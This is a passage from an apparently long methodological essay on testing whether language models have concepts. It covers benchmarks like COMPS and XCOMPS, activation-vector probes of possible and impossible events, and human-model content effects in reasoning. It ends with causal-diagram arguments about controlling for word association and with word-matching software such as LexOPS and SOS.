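The taxonomic measure depends on how close two concepts are in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. The second measure divides the number of properties two concepts share by the number that at least one of them has. The third is the cosine between word vectors. The three measures use different scales, so scores of 0.88 for the horse and 0.75 for the giraffe do not mean that a horse is more like a zebra than a giraffe is.

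The score is the log probability of the property phrase alone, given the concept:

log P(has striped patterns | A zebra) against log P(has striped patterns | A horse)

Both sides of the comparison use the same phrase, so its frequency and length cancel, and the score does not include the probability of the word "zebra".

Misra and colleagues tested 22 models, from small ones that fill in blanks to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the wrong concept was similar to the right one rather than random. GPT-J scored 76% when the wrong concepts were chosen by co-occurrence, the best score on any of the similar sets, while the weakest model scored 71% on the random set. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to prefer the right concept to all four wrong ones, GPT-J scored 53%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

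These models could clearly make finer distinctions than the one between a bear and a bottle, but they may have done so through association alone. "Zebra" and "giraffe" appear in much the same contexts, but "striped" is far more closely associated with "zebra". COMPS matches the two animals with each other but does not control for how strongly each is associated with the property.

Misra and colleagues dealt with this in further animal-only versions of the test that introduce nonsense words. The averages are for all 22 models.

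| Version | Example (right / wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A zebra / horse has striped patterns. | 67% |
| Nonsense word | A wug is a zebra / horse. Therefore, a wug has striped patterns. | 69% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a horse. A wug is a zebra. Therefore, a wug / dax has striped patterns. | 59% |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a zebra. A dax is a horse. Therefore, a wug / dax has striped patterns. | 47% |

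The nonsense word rules out memory of the exact phrase, but "zebra" is still in one text and "horse" in the other. In the last two versions, both animals appear before either conclusion, so the link between zebras and stripes favours neither "wug" nor "dax". With the distractor in between, the models were no better than chance. GPT-J was 26 points below chance, even on items where it had got the plain fact right. On a smaller sample, all the GPT-3 models the researchers tried also fell below chance, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The models seem to have attached the property to whichever nonsense word came last.

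This is the cleanest control for association in COMPS, and the models failed it. It is less clear that they failed because they lacked the concept. The task also requires a model to remember which nonsense word goes with which animal, and one that knows about zebras could still lose track of which animal the wug is. Misra and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, and they leave open whether the distraction would affect people too. They also gave the models no examples of the task. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems, which are much better at following such chains. Researchers still use the older tests. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracks COMPS and EWoK scores during training to study how models learn, and Studdiford and Lupyan modelled their everyday scenarios on EWoK.

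A model that has the concept of a toaster might be expected to apply it in Hungarian as well as in German. In *XCOMPS*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate the COMPS concepts into 17 languages and had human experts correct the translations. They tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by asking it directly, by comparing sentence probabilities and by training a classifier on its internal activity. The model again did worse when the concepts were similar. It easily picked a toaster over a wren as a device for heating food, but had more trouble when the alternative was a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a kettle. Scores were also lower in languages with less training text, such as Hungarian and Catalan, and in languages that build long words out of many parts.

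He and colleagues infer that the model has no general conceptual mechanism that works across languages, but their scoring makes this hard to establish. Their probability measure covers the whole sentence, unlike the one in COMPS, so it includes the probability of the word for "toaster" or "kettle", which depends partly on the word's frequency and length. Tokenizers also tend to split words into more pieces in languages with little training text, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to concepts. The finding about word structure rests on few languages, and the group with the simplest words contains only Vietnamese and Chinese. Some sentences are also slightly unnatural, such as the Spanish example, which lacks the article before "toaster". However, the classifier's results closely followed the probability results, so the pattern does not depend on one way of scoring.

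### Looking inside the model

Lepori and colleagues looked for the distinction between possible and impossible events in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads, rather than in sentence probabilities. They used four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that could chill a drink in any world.

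To separate two categories, say probable and impossible, they took pairs of nearly identical sentences from *Shades of Zero*. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They then subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs:

v = average of (activations for the probable sentence − activations for the impossible sentence)

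To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's activations with v and labeled the sentence with the higher result as the probable one.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose one pair of sentences gives (3, 1) for the probable sentence and (1, 2) for the impossible one, a difference of (2, −1). A second pair gives (2, 4) and (0, 3), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is (2, 0). The second number, which may reflect the topic of the sentence, has cancelled out. To classify a new pair with activations (5, 1) and (4, 6), we multiply each number by the matching number in the average and add the results. The totals are 10 and 8, so the first sentence is classified as the probable one.

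Lepori and colleagues built a separate vector for each pair of categories, chose the best layer by cross-validation, and tested the vectors on three other sets of sentences. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probabilities on every distinction, sometimes by a wide margin. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probabilities were better at separating probable from inconceivable sentences.

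The distinctions also emerged in the same order across model sizes, from small to large, across layers, from early to late, and over the course of training. Inconceivable sentences separated from the rest first, and improbable sentences separated from impossible ones last. Young children also have trouble telling the improbable from the impossible. The order is consistent with gradual concept learning, but the coarsest distinctions may also be the ones that show up most clearly in word statistics.

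### Agreement with people, and the word properties

People do not always sort events as the researchers do. Lepori and colleagues tried to predict the share of participants who would put each event in each category. They gave every sentence three scores, one from each of three vectors, and fitted a regression to all the sentences but one, which they then predicted. The vectors gave a closer fit than sentence probability, and than random directions in the activations. The table gives the percentage of people who called an event possible, and the percentages predicted from Gemma-2-9B:

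| Someone is about to ... | People | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| clean a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The last three rows are especially informative because "hours", "days" and "years" are all common, short and natural in a sentence about time. The vectors still put them in the right order and reflect people's doubts about five days. However, six sentences chosen as illustrations are weak evidence, and the regressions did not include word frequency or association as predictors. The vectors also supplied three numbers per sentence while probability supplied one, although the random directions also supplied three and did worse.

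The control for frequency was partial. *Shades of Zero* estimates that the sentences in its four categories occur about equally often in large collections of text, but the words in them may still differ. For example, baking a cake inside a freezer is one of its impossible events, and the inconceivable version replaces "freezer" with "sigh". A vector built from such pairs might only reflect that "sigh" is abstract. Consistent with this, scores on the vector between impossible and inconceivable correlated with ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture. Lepori and colleagues suggest instead that people may use imagination to tell the two categories apart.

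Two of the other sets of sentences make the simple explanation less likely. One contains pairs that differ only in word order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both the vectors and sentence probabilities separated these pairs reliably. The other set consists of the items by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues in which association favours the wrong ending. For example, scientific research is funded by either a traveller or a microscope, and the microscope is more closely associated with research but cannot fund it. Sentence probabilities systematically favoured the wrong ending in these items, as Michaelov and colleagues had found, but the vectors did not.

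On the microscope items, though, another method did about as well as the difference vectors. Lepori and colleagues also tested the directions in which activations vary most on ordinary Wikipedia text, which have no special connection with possibility, and again chose the one that best split the categories. Only the difference vectors worked on both sets of items, which still counts in their favour. Neither set includes events that break a law of nature, such as chilling a drink with fire. Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors on such events only in sentences without a comparable control for association.

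### Does the model use the distinction?

If a vector separates possible from impossible sentences, the model's activations contain information about that difference. Showing that the model uses the concept also requires showing that its output depends on this information.

The microscope items complicate this inference. The activations separate the traveller from the microscope, yet the model gives the microscope the higher probability. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy. The vectors draw on activations at the end of the sentence, after the model has processed "microscope", whereas the probability of "microscope" depends only on the words before it. A model could represent the oddity after processing the word without having used it to predict the word. It might still use that information to answer a question about the sentence, but Lepori and colleagues did not test this.

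To try to change what models write, the researchers added the vectors, multiplied by five, to the activations of two small models as these continued 30 sentence openings. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. The vector for impossible events produced a song, a video game or a snake, and the one for inconceivable events produced a smile. Other continuations were less convincing, such as the "impossible" suggestion of measuring furniture with a laser, which can be done. Surprisal, measured by the original model, rose in the expected order, from normal text to improbable, impossible and then inconceivable text.

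Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A large push in almost any direction can make a model's text stranger, and they compared their results only with the unmodified model, not with an equally large push in a random direction. The evidence would be more persuasive if removing the direction left the model unable to answer questions about what is possible but still able to answer other questions as well as before.

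## The case that association is part of human reasoning too

On the third view, people as well as models rely on word association when they answer concept tests, and people also rely on familiar content in general. Controlling for association seems obviously right if only models rely on it and people answer from knowledge.

### Content effects in logic

Logic problems show the influence of content most clearly, because the right answer depends only on an argument's form. People seldom accept the argument that all students read, some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors. If "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", they often accept it, although the form is the same and the argument is still invalid. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason more accurately when the content of a problem supports the right answer. In a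 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if they found the conclusion believable.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with language models on such arguments and on two other tasks. One was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The other was the Wason selection task, in which participants choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. When the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7, but most people pick D and 3. They do better when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

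Later versions of the paper, up to 2024, cover five models, including GPT-3.5. On the puddle sentences, people and models were accurate whatever the content. On the arguments, all five models and the human participants did better when belief and logic pointed the same way. On the card task, the models also tended to do better with realistic rules. Most people were near chance on that task, and only the slowest 15% beat it, and only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and made somewhat different mistakes.

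Lampinen and colleagues scored answers with the frequency correction that Holtzman and colleagues proposed. The content effects remained when they used raw probabilities instead, so the correction did not create them. Models also tended to succeed on the same items as people, even after controlling for the type of problem. The link was weak. The reported test statistics imply partial correlations of roughly 0.12 for the puddle sentences and 0.26 for the arguments.

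Models might have copied human mistakes directly from human text, or they might have learned from that text, as people learn from life, that believable conclusions are usually true. Lampinen and colleagues leave both explanations open. If models only copy the mistakes, their agreement with people is weak evidence about how either reasons.

### Everyday scenarios

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the same sensitivity to content in everyday reasoning about causes. They wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a blank and two possible completions, and grouped them into 11 categories. The blank is the outcome of an action in some scenarios and its cause in others. After excluding 20 inattentive recruits, they had 142 participants, who each completed 55 scenarios. They also tested 46 models, 42 of them with open weights.

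People chose correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows eight of the categories for people and for gemma-4-12b, the model that best fitted human answers. The model's gap is its raw score for the correct completion minus its raw score for the wrong one, so a negative gap means the wrong completion scored higher.

| Category | Example | People correct | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
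| Object changes state | Ali pours water in the cup. The cup is wet. | 92% | 15.7 |
| Object keeps its state | Ali fills the sink. The empty glass on the table is dry. | 79% | 2.7 |
| Position changes | Ali tilts the right side of the seesaw down. The left side goes up. | 88% | 12.0 |
| Position stays the same | Ali, behind the statue, turns around. He is still behind it. | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front, back, left and right, distant places | Chicago is in front of Ali, who turns around. It is now behind him. | 75% | 4.5 |
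| The same, nearby objects | The painting is in front of Ali, who turns around. | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass, distant places | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. It is still north. | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass, nearby objects | The painting is north of Ali, who turns around. | 58% | −7.3 |

The correlation of 0.89 between people and gemma-4-12b comes from 22 such averages, one for each category and form of question. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that someone with an abstract model of space should find the painting as easy as Chicago, since turning around never changes what is north. They suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind an outdoor scene, where compass directions come naturally, and "painting" an indoor one, where they don't. If so, nearby objects should be easier when the question is about front and back. Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that they were, but the averages show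 that they were harder, so the results support an influence of content but not this explanation of it.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the errors. A second group of participants (70 in one part of the paper, 49 in another) saw the scenarios they had answered wrongly again later in the session. They tended to repeat their errors and even justified them in writing. A wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by 3.84. Calculating that figure also requires repeats of scenarios people answered correctly, but the description of the procedure includes none, so the figure is hard to interpret.

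The most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and gemma-4-12b scored 61%. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning for scenarios that people found harder. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes a similar overlap on 160 problems about finding the best explanation. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who solved it, after controlling for prompt length but not for word frequency or association.

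### How the study examined association

Agreement was weaker within categories. In Studdiford and Lupyan's regression across the 42 open models, which held category and question form constant, human accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher when a model's gap was one standard deviation larger. A fuller regression gave each category its own slope, which was 5.0 points for scenarios in which an object moves and about zero for compass directions with nearby objects. Models and people both did poorly on that last category, but the models' gaps as a group did not predict which of its scenarios people would get wrong.

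Studdiford and Lupyan then added two measures of word statistics. The first was mean trigram frequency, the average probability of each word given the two before it. The second was the scenario's total surprisal under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The slope fell only slightly, from 0.027 to 0.026.

This is weaker evidence against word association than it looks, because both measures describe how ordinary the wording of the whole scenario is, and neither compares how closely "breaks" and "doesn't break" relate to the glass on the table. The regression also did not include free-association norms, word vectors or frequencies for the two answers.

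Scenarios in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer tested this more directly. If a glass is on the table and Ali bumps the lamp, the glass should stay intact, but "glass" and "bumps" are both associated with breaking. The "keeps its state" and "position stays the same" rows of the table contain such cases, and people and models both did worse on them.

Content can greatly change people's answers. In a further set of 96 scenarios, only the object varied within each of six templates. In one template, some food or drink is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When the item was coffee, 79% of people answered that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. The correlation between gemma-4-12b and people on this set was 0.40.

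The stew result could come from a sensible inference about cooks rather than from association. A reader may suppose that the story mentions the stove because Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous.

### Content-sensitive and abstract components

To find out what produced the agreement, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads (which they often call neurons), the components that pass information between words in a model. For each scenario, they made three changes to the content that kept the right answer the same, such as "painting" to "vase", and three changes to the relation that altered the answer, such as "north" to "south". They then ran the original scenario but replaced a single head's output with its output from a changed version.

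Suppose the model's gap on the original scenario is 4.0. Replacing one head's output with its output from the "vase" version lowers the gap to 1.0, a change of 3.0. Using its output from the "south" version instead lowers the gap only to 3.5, a change of 0.5. This head is content-sensitive because the first change is 2.5 larger than the second. A head with the opposite pattern counts as abstract.

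In gemma-4-12b, the activity of the most content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy better than that of the most abstract heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also quickly reduced the model's correlation with people. Switching off the abstract heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The pattern was similar across 15 models.

However, the test may favour content-sensitive heads. Its target is how often people get a scenario right, which reflects how hard they find it. A head that tracks only north and south could help a model choose the right answer but carry little information about difficulty. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off may disrupt more of the later processing. The random heads were not matched to them by layer.

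Sensitivity to content can also involve more than word association. An attention head that responds differently to a vase and a phone may reflect knowledge of which one breaks. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models could translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Invented words have no associations of their own, so the models must also match patterns in sentence structure.

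### Three causal diagrams

Whether to control for association depends on its place among the causes of people's and models' answers. At least three causal diagrams, with arrows running from causes to effects, are plausible for a concept test.

Association may affect both people's and models' answers separately from conceptual knowledge, which also affects both. In that case, association and knowledge are correlated in the test only because the sensible endings chosen for it also happen to be associated with the context. Controlling for association then removes a confound, and any remaining agreement between people and models is better evidence of shared knowledge.

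Association may instead be a step through which knowledge affects the answers. People know that glass breaks, so they talk and write about broken glass. The words become associated in memory and in text, and this association helps produce the answer. In a causal diagram, arrows would run from knowledge to association and from association to the answers, perhaps with another arrow directly from knowledge to the answers. Controlling for association would then block part of the effect of knowledge, which is called over-control. *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises against including such an intermediate variable when the total effect is of interest.

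Association may be a mechanism that people and models share. The content of a scenario would then trigger the same kind of associative process in both, and that process would produce both sets of answers. In that case, controlling for association removes the similarity that the researcher set out to study, so a lack of remaining agreement wouldn't show that people and models reason differently.

A regression can give identical figures under different diagrams. Suppose that one more unit of knowledge goes with 0.8 more units of association. Each unit of association raises a model's score by 0.5, and each unit of knowledge raises it directly by 0.2. A regression on knowledge alone gives

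0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

and adding association to the regression reduces this to 0.2. If association is an outside cause, 0.2 is the correct effect of knowledge and 0.6 exaggerates it. If association is a step, 0.6 is the correct total and the control has discarded two thirds of it. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021) derives the same loss in general form. With a purely associative mechanism there is no direct effect, so the two figures would be 0.4 and 0.

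The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 therefore can't show which diagram is right. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, explains that leaving out a confounder or an intermediate step changes the estimate, but only the confounder belongs in the regression.

### Why word vectors make over-control likely

People write about scissors cutting paper, hair and cloth because scissors cut those things. A program that learns word vectors from text alone therefore places "scissors" close to "cut" and "knife", which reflects a fact about the world. A researcher who removes everything that the vectors predict will also remove some knowledge of the world. Free-association norms have the same problem, since someone may reply "break" to "glass" because glass breaks.

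Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, show that bias and knowledge can closely coincide inside a model. They trained small networks on items in a fixed order, much as people learn the relative sizes of animals. They then gave the networks statements that reversed this order and asked questions about the new order. When the networks did not reason step by step, they mostly answered according to the old order.

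Russin and colleagues located the direction in the networks' activations that encoded an item's rank, and erased it. This removed the bias towards the old order but also sharply reduced accuracy on questions about the familiar order, so the same direction had carried both the bias and the useful knowledge. Accuracy after step-by-step reasoning about the new statements remained largely unchanged. In Qwen3-32B, a full-sized language model, erasing the corresponding direction for US state populations also reduced accuracy on familiar comparisons without harming such reasoning.

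How much knowledge a control removes depends on the measure and the item. In the data of Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, "guest" and "stamp" have the same average cosine with their contexts, although only a guest could discover a cure. Controlling for those cosines would remove little of that distinction, but it would remove more of the difference between "doctor" and "stamp", because "doctor" is more plausible and also has the higher cosine.

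Surprisal from a language model is a riskier control, because it may reflect knowledge of the whole sentence. In the extreme case, controlling for the scores of a nearly identical model would leave almost nothing to explain, whatever knowledge the two models contained. GPT-2 is much weaker than gemma-4-12b, so this is unlikely to have been a serious problem for Studdiford and Lupyan, and their slope barely changed with the control.

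### The sceptical reply

Sceptics can accept that people reason by association and still reject agreement between people and a model as evidence of concepts. Suppose both expect the glass to break because they associate "glass" with "break". They will both predict that it breaks when Ali bumps it and also, wrongly, when he bumps the lamp instead. Their agreement is evidence that they share a habit, not that either has an abstract concept of cause that distinguishes the two cases.

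I think this reply is right about abstract concepts, and it is compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's conclusion. They argue that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, but they allow that people can also form abstract causal models and notice their mistakes on reflection. Their study is better evidence that people and models reason similarly than that they share abstract knowledge.

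Similar answers are not enough to show that people and models share a mechanism. Dacey (2016), in *Rethinking associations in psychology*, argues that "association" is an abstract label for causal relations between mental states, which different mechanisms could implement. People and models may both associate glass with breaking, but through different mechanisms.

People can also set associations aside when some models can't. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and models puzzles that pair words with strings of letters. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. People and the best models could usually complete the letter pattern without any words. When unrelated words replaced the shape names, the share of expected answers was lower than on the original puzzles by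 about 15 percentage points for people, but by 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4. Newer models may do better.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the 14 models tested showed belief bias, as people do. But they were better at judging logical form than at judging plausibility, which is the reverse of the usual human pattern.

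People do not reason only by association either. Russin and colleagues taught 40 people an order of seven items, then asked them about pairs. People were more accurate when the items were further apart, as if they were comparing positions on a remembered scale. When the items were new and the relations were in view, people became slower and less accurate as the distance grew, which suggests that they worked through the relations one by one. Of 18 language models, 15 showed the same reversal in accuracy. People and models may therefore share a step-by-step method as well as a reliance on familiar content, and a test of agreement between them should examine both.

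### An experiment to separate the diagrams

To tell the diagrams apart, researchers would have to change association and knowledge independently. *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children’s inductive generalization* describes a way to change association alone. Children listened to a stream of speech in which "seal" and "dolphin" occurred together. They then heard that a seal had a new property and chose whether a dolphin or a whale also had it. The two choices were similar in meaning, so a preference for the dolphin would have come from hearing the words together.

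Pairing words in this way would not be enough, since all three diagrams have an arrow from association to the answers. The experiment would also need to teach new facts. Researchers could invent a tool called a "blick" and teach people and models that it cuts glass, using a description or a picture that avoids the word "glass". They would measure the association between "blick" and "glass" before and after, and ask questions whose answers depend on what a blick can do. The diagrams predict different results:

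| Change | Outside cause | Step from knowledge | Shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair the words without teaching the fact | Answers change | Answers change | Answers change on the same items in people and models |
| Teach the fact without pairing the words | Answers change but association does not | Both change | Answers change only as far as association does |
| Teach the fact, then cancel any new association | The fact keeps its full effect | The effect shrinks | The effect disappears |

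The last row is the most informative. In a model, researchers could try to cancel the association by erasing a direction, as Russin and colleagues did with rank. In their small networks, erasing rank removed the familiar order itself, so researchers would have to check that erasing the association had not removed the fact.

To remove an association in people, researchers would need an indirect method, such as pairing "blick" with many other materials until "glass" no longer stands out. They could also compare hurried with unhurried answers, because time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe. Neither method is likely to remove an association completely, so any small effect the fact still had could come from knowledge acting directly or from the remaining association.

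## Can words be matched without distorting the test?

Association may play a part in reasoning, but few people would say that a word's length or frequency is part of its meaning. The simplest way to keep length and frequency from affecting a concept test is to choose words that hardly differ in either. Psychologists have long done this by hand, and several programs now automate it.

### The procedure

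A researcher might test whether a model knows that only living things can be frightened. Each item reads "The thunder frightened the ...", with a living thing as the sensible ending and a lifeless one as the odd ending. The researcher lists candidate words for the two conditions, living and lifeless, along with each word's properties. The researcher then sets a tolerance for each property, which is the largest difference allowed between two paired words, pairs the words, and checks whether the two lists are balanced overall.

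Suppose paired words must have the same number of letters and Zipf values within 0.2 of each other, so that one word is at most 1.6 times as common as the other. The table applies these rules to ten candidates. The Zipf values come from the British subtitles that van Heuven and colleagues collected, and those without decimals are rounded.

| Candidate | Condition | Letters | Zipf | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
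| intruder | living | 8 | 3.29 | paired with "bagpipes" |
| warthog | living | 7 | 2.98 | paired with "crumpet" |
| minstrel | living | 8 | 2.91 | lost, too rare for "bagpipes" |
| choirboy | living | 8 | 2.56 | lost, too rare for "bagpipes" |
| doorkeeper | living | 10 | 2 | lost, no lifeless word as long |
| bagpipes | lifeless | 8 | 3.16 | paired with "intruder" |
| crumpet | lifeless | 7 | 2.85 | paired with "warthog" |
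| strand | lifeless | 6 | 3.48 | lost, no living word as short |
| muffin | lifeless | 6 | 4 | lost, no living word as short |
| bedroom | lifeless | 7 | 5 | lost, too common for "warthog" |

Six of the ten words drop out. Letting lengths differ by up to two letters could produce three pairs instead of two: "intruder" with "strand", "warthog" with "bagpipes" and "minstrel" with "crumpet". But then the words in every pair would differ in length.

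In both strict pairs, the living word is more common by 0.13, so the differences don't cancel out. Since frequency is one of the two terms in a log probability, the sensible endings start with an advantage of about 35%. A tolerance limits the size of the differences but not their direction, so the lists need a final check.

### Two ways to automate the choice

LexOPS is a free package for the programming language R that comes with 262,532 English words. The example in its guide, *The Generate Pipeline*, keeps only words that at least 90% of people know. It splits them into abstract and concrete words, and splits each of those groups by how common the words' letter pairs are, which makes four conditions. The tolerances are the ones used above. The program then works as follows:

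1. It chooses one condition to supply a reference word and draws an unused word from it at random.
2. In each of the other conditions, it finds all the unused words within the tolerances of the reference word.
3. It draws one of these at random from each condition and stores the set. If a condition has none, it gives up on that reference word and draws another.
4. It repeats this until it has enough sets or runs out of words, and each condition supplies the reference word about equally often.

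By default, the program compares words only with the reference, so two matched words can differ more from each other than from the reference. In one set in the guide, the reference is "reasoned" and the other words are "subtlety", "choirboy" and "minstrel". "Subtlety" and "choirboy" are each within 0.2 of "reasoned" but 0.35 apart from each other. The problem does not arise with only two conditions. For larger sets, a stricter setting compares every word with all the others.

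Armstrong, Watson and Plaut took a different approach in *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* (2012). Their program, SOS, starts with complete lists and improves them by swapping words. As Boland, Bunder and Heathcote, in *Picking Items for Experimental Sets*, describe it, the researcher sets hard constraints, which the lists must meet, and soft constraints, which the program satisfies as far as it can. Each soft constraint has a cost. For two lists A and B that should have the same average frequency, the cost is

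cost = w × |mean Zipf of A − mean Zipf of B|^p

where w is the weight the researcher gives to frequency and p is usually 2, so that large differences cost disproportionately more. The program adds up the costs, proposes a random swap and works out the new total. If the total falls, the swap stands.

If the total rises, the swap may still stand. SOS uses simulated annealing, a method that borrows the idea of a slowly cooling metal. A common rule for it is

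probability of accepting = exp(−increase in cost / temperature)

At a temperature of 0.05, the program would accept an increase of 0.02 about 67% of the time. At 0.005, it would do so about 2% of the time. The temperature falls during the search until the program accepts only improvements. Accepting some bad swaps early helps the program escape lists that no single swap can improve, even though much better lists exist. Trying every combination is rarely practical. Niemensivu (2024), in *New metaheuristic approaches for optimal stimuli selection*, calculates that there are more than 10^13 ways to choose two lists of 16 words from only 50.

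The choice of weights can determine whether the program accepts a swap, as an example from the thunder test shows. The lists "intruder, warthog" and "bagpipes, crumpet" have average Zipf values of 3.14 and 3.01. With a weight of 1 on frequency, this difference adds 0.017 to the total the program tries to minimize. Replacing "warthog" with "minstrel" lowers that amount to 0.009, but the average lengths now differ by half a letter, which adds 0.25 times the weight on length. With a length weight of 0.01, the total falls and the program accepts the swap. With a length weight of 1, the total rises to 0.26, and the program would almost certainly reject the swap except at a high temperature.

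SOS can match words in pairs or match only the averages of the lists. Matching averages keeps words that have no partner, but it can hide large differences between the lists. Boland and colleagues give the example of one list with three words of each length from one to five letters and another with fifteen words of three letters. The average length is the same, but the spread of lengths is very different. In a model test, matching average frequency could similarly hide a few very rare words in one list. Boland and colleagues instead match the whole distribution of each property using integer programming, a method that can prove it has found the best solution. They report better lists in less time than with SOS, but with less flexibility in what the researcher can specify.

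### What a model test needs in addition

Psychologists built these programs for human readers, so it made sense to match words on number of letters and frequency in subtitles. For a model, researchers have to match length in tokens, using that model's own tokenizer. They have to count the tokens with the word in its sentence, because many tokenizers tokenize a word differently when it follows a space.

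If the test covers several models, the words in each pair should have equal token counts in every model. Otherwise different models need different lists, and their scores are harder to compare. Using only single-token words is simpler, but single tokens are mostly common strings, so this would probably remove "warthog", along with most of the words in the table.

Frequency needs a similar change, from counts in television subtitles to counts in the model's training text. "Crumpet", for example, is presumably more common on British television than in web text written largely by Americans. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers can count its words directly. When the training data is private, the nearest substitute is a large sample of web text. A study of human-model agreement needs both subtitle and training-text counts, since subtitles may be closer to the participants' experience,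 but matching words on each additional property leaves fewer candidates.

### Matching association in context

A word's length and frequency don't depend on the sentence, so a researcher can look them up once. Its association does. "Medication" is strongly associated with a sentence about curing a disease and hardly at all with one about a hotel entrance. The researcher therefore has to calculate association separately for every candidate in every sentence, which means 1,000 values for 20 sentences and 50 candidates.

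LexOPS can suggest matched words, but a person still has to check that they fit the sentence. When used to find a replacement for "butterfly" in "The man had never seen such an enormous butterfly before" that people learn later in life, it suggests "satellite", "orchestra", "champagne" and "machinery". All four are nouns that closely match "butterfly" in length, frequency and concreteness, but "champagne" would be odd in this sentence.

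In a study of how well a model's scores agree with people's ratings across items, association has to match within each item, or the researcher has to vary it on purpose. Equal averages are not enough. Suppose association favours the sensible ending in ten items and the odd ending in ten others, by the same amount. The average difference is zero, and a model whose choices depended only on association would score 50%, as it should. But its scores would still vary with association from item to item. If people's ratings did too, the model's scores would agree with them even though those scores reflected nothing about the concept.

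### Balanced and crossed designs

In a balanced design, the right and wrong endings of each item are equally associated with the context. "Guest" and "stamp" come close to this in the sentence about the cure. A model that scores above chance on such items must be using something other than the association the researcher measured. A balanced test can't show how the model behaves when the wrong ending is more strongly associated with the context, because it contains no such items.

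A crossed design varies association and the concept independently, so that association sometimes supports the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. Michaelov and colleagues did this with "medication" and "stamp" as impossible endings. The two kinds of item together make it possible to estimate both influences. Let k be the model's preference for the possible ending and a the pull of association, both in log probability. If they simply add up, then

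gap when association helps = k + a

gap when association hurts = k − a

so k is half the sum of the two gaps and a is half the difference. Gaps of 3 and −1 give k = 1 and a = 2. This model does prefer possible endings, but association is twice as strong.

Accuracy alone would not show that. If every item behaved the same way, the model would score 100% when association helps and 0% when it hurts. So would a model with k = 0 and a = 2, which has no preference for possible endings. A crossed test is therefore most useful when researchers report the sizes of the gaps as well as the percentage correct. The calculation also assumes that association has an equally strong effect in both kinds of item. This may not hold if the related impossible words are more strongly related than the related possible ones.

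A crossed test also suits researchers who regard association as part of human reasoning, because it keeps association in the test. They can check whether association misleads the model and people on the same items.

### Judging the balance

Researchers often use a significance test to check whether their word lists match. If a t-test on word frequency gives a p-value above 0.05, they write that the conditions "did not differ" in frequency. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, surveyed articles published in *Brain & Language* between 2011 and 2013. Of the 86 articles that reported measured properties of their words or participants, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of those 58 treated a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

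Sassenhagen and Alday object that such a test answers the wrong question. It uses a sample to draw conclusions about a wider population, such as all the names of living things in English. But the researcher has no need to infer anything about words that are not in the test, and can simply measure the difference between those that are. The p-value also depends heavily on how many words there are. A standardised difference does not have this problem:

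d = (mean of list A − mean of list B) / standard deviation within the lists

The table shows what an ordinary t-test would make of three pairs of lists.

| Words per list | Standardised difference | p-value | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.12 | matched |
| 100 | 0.5 | below 0.001 | not matched |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 | not matched |

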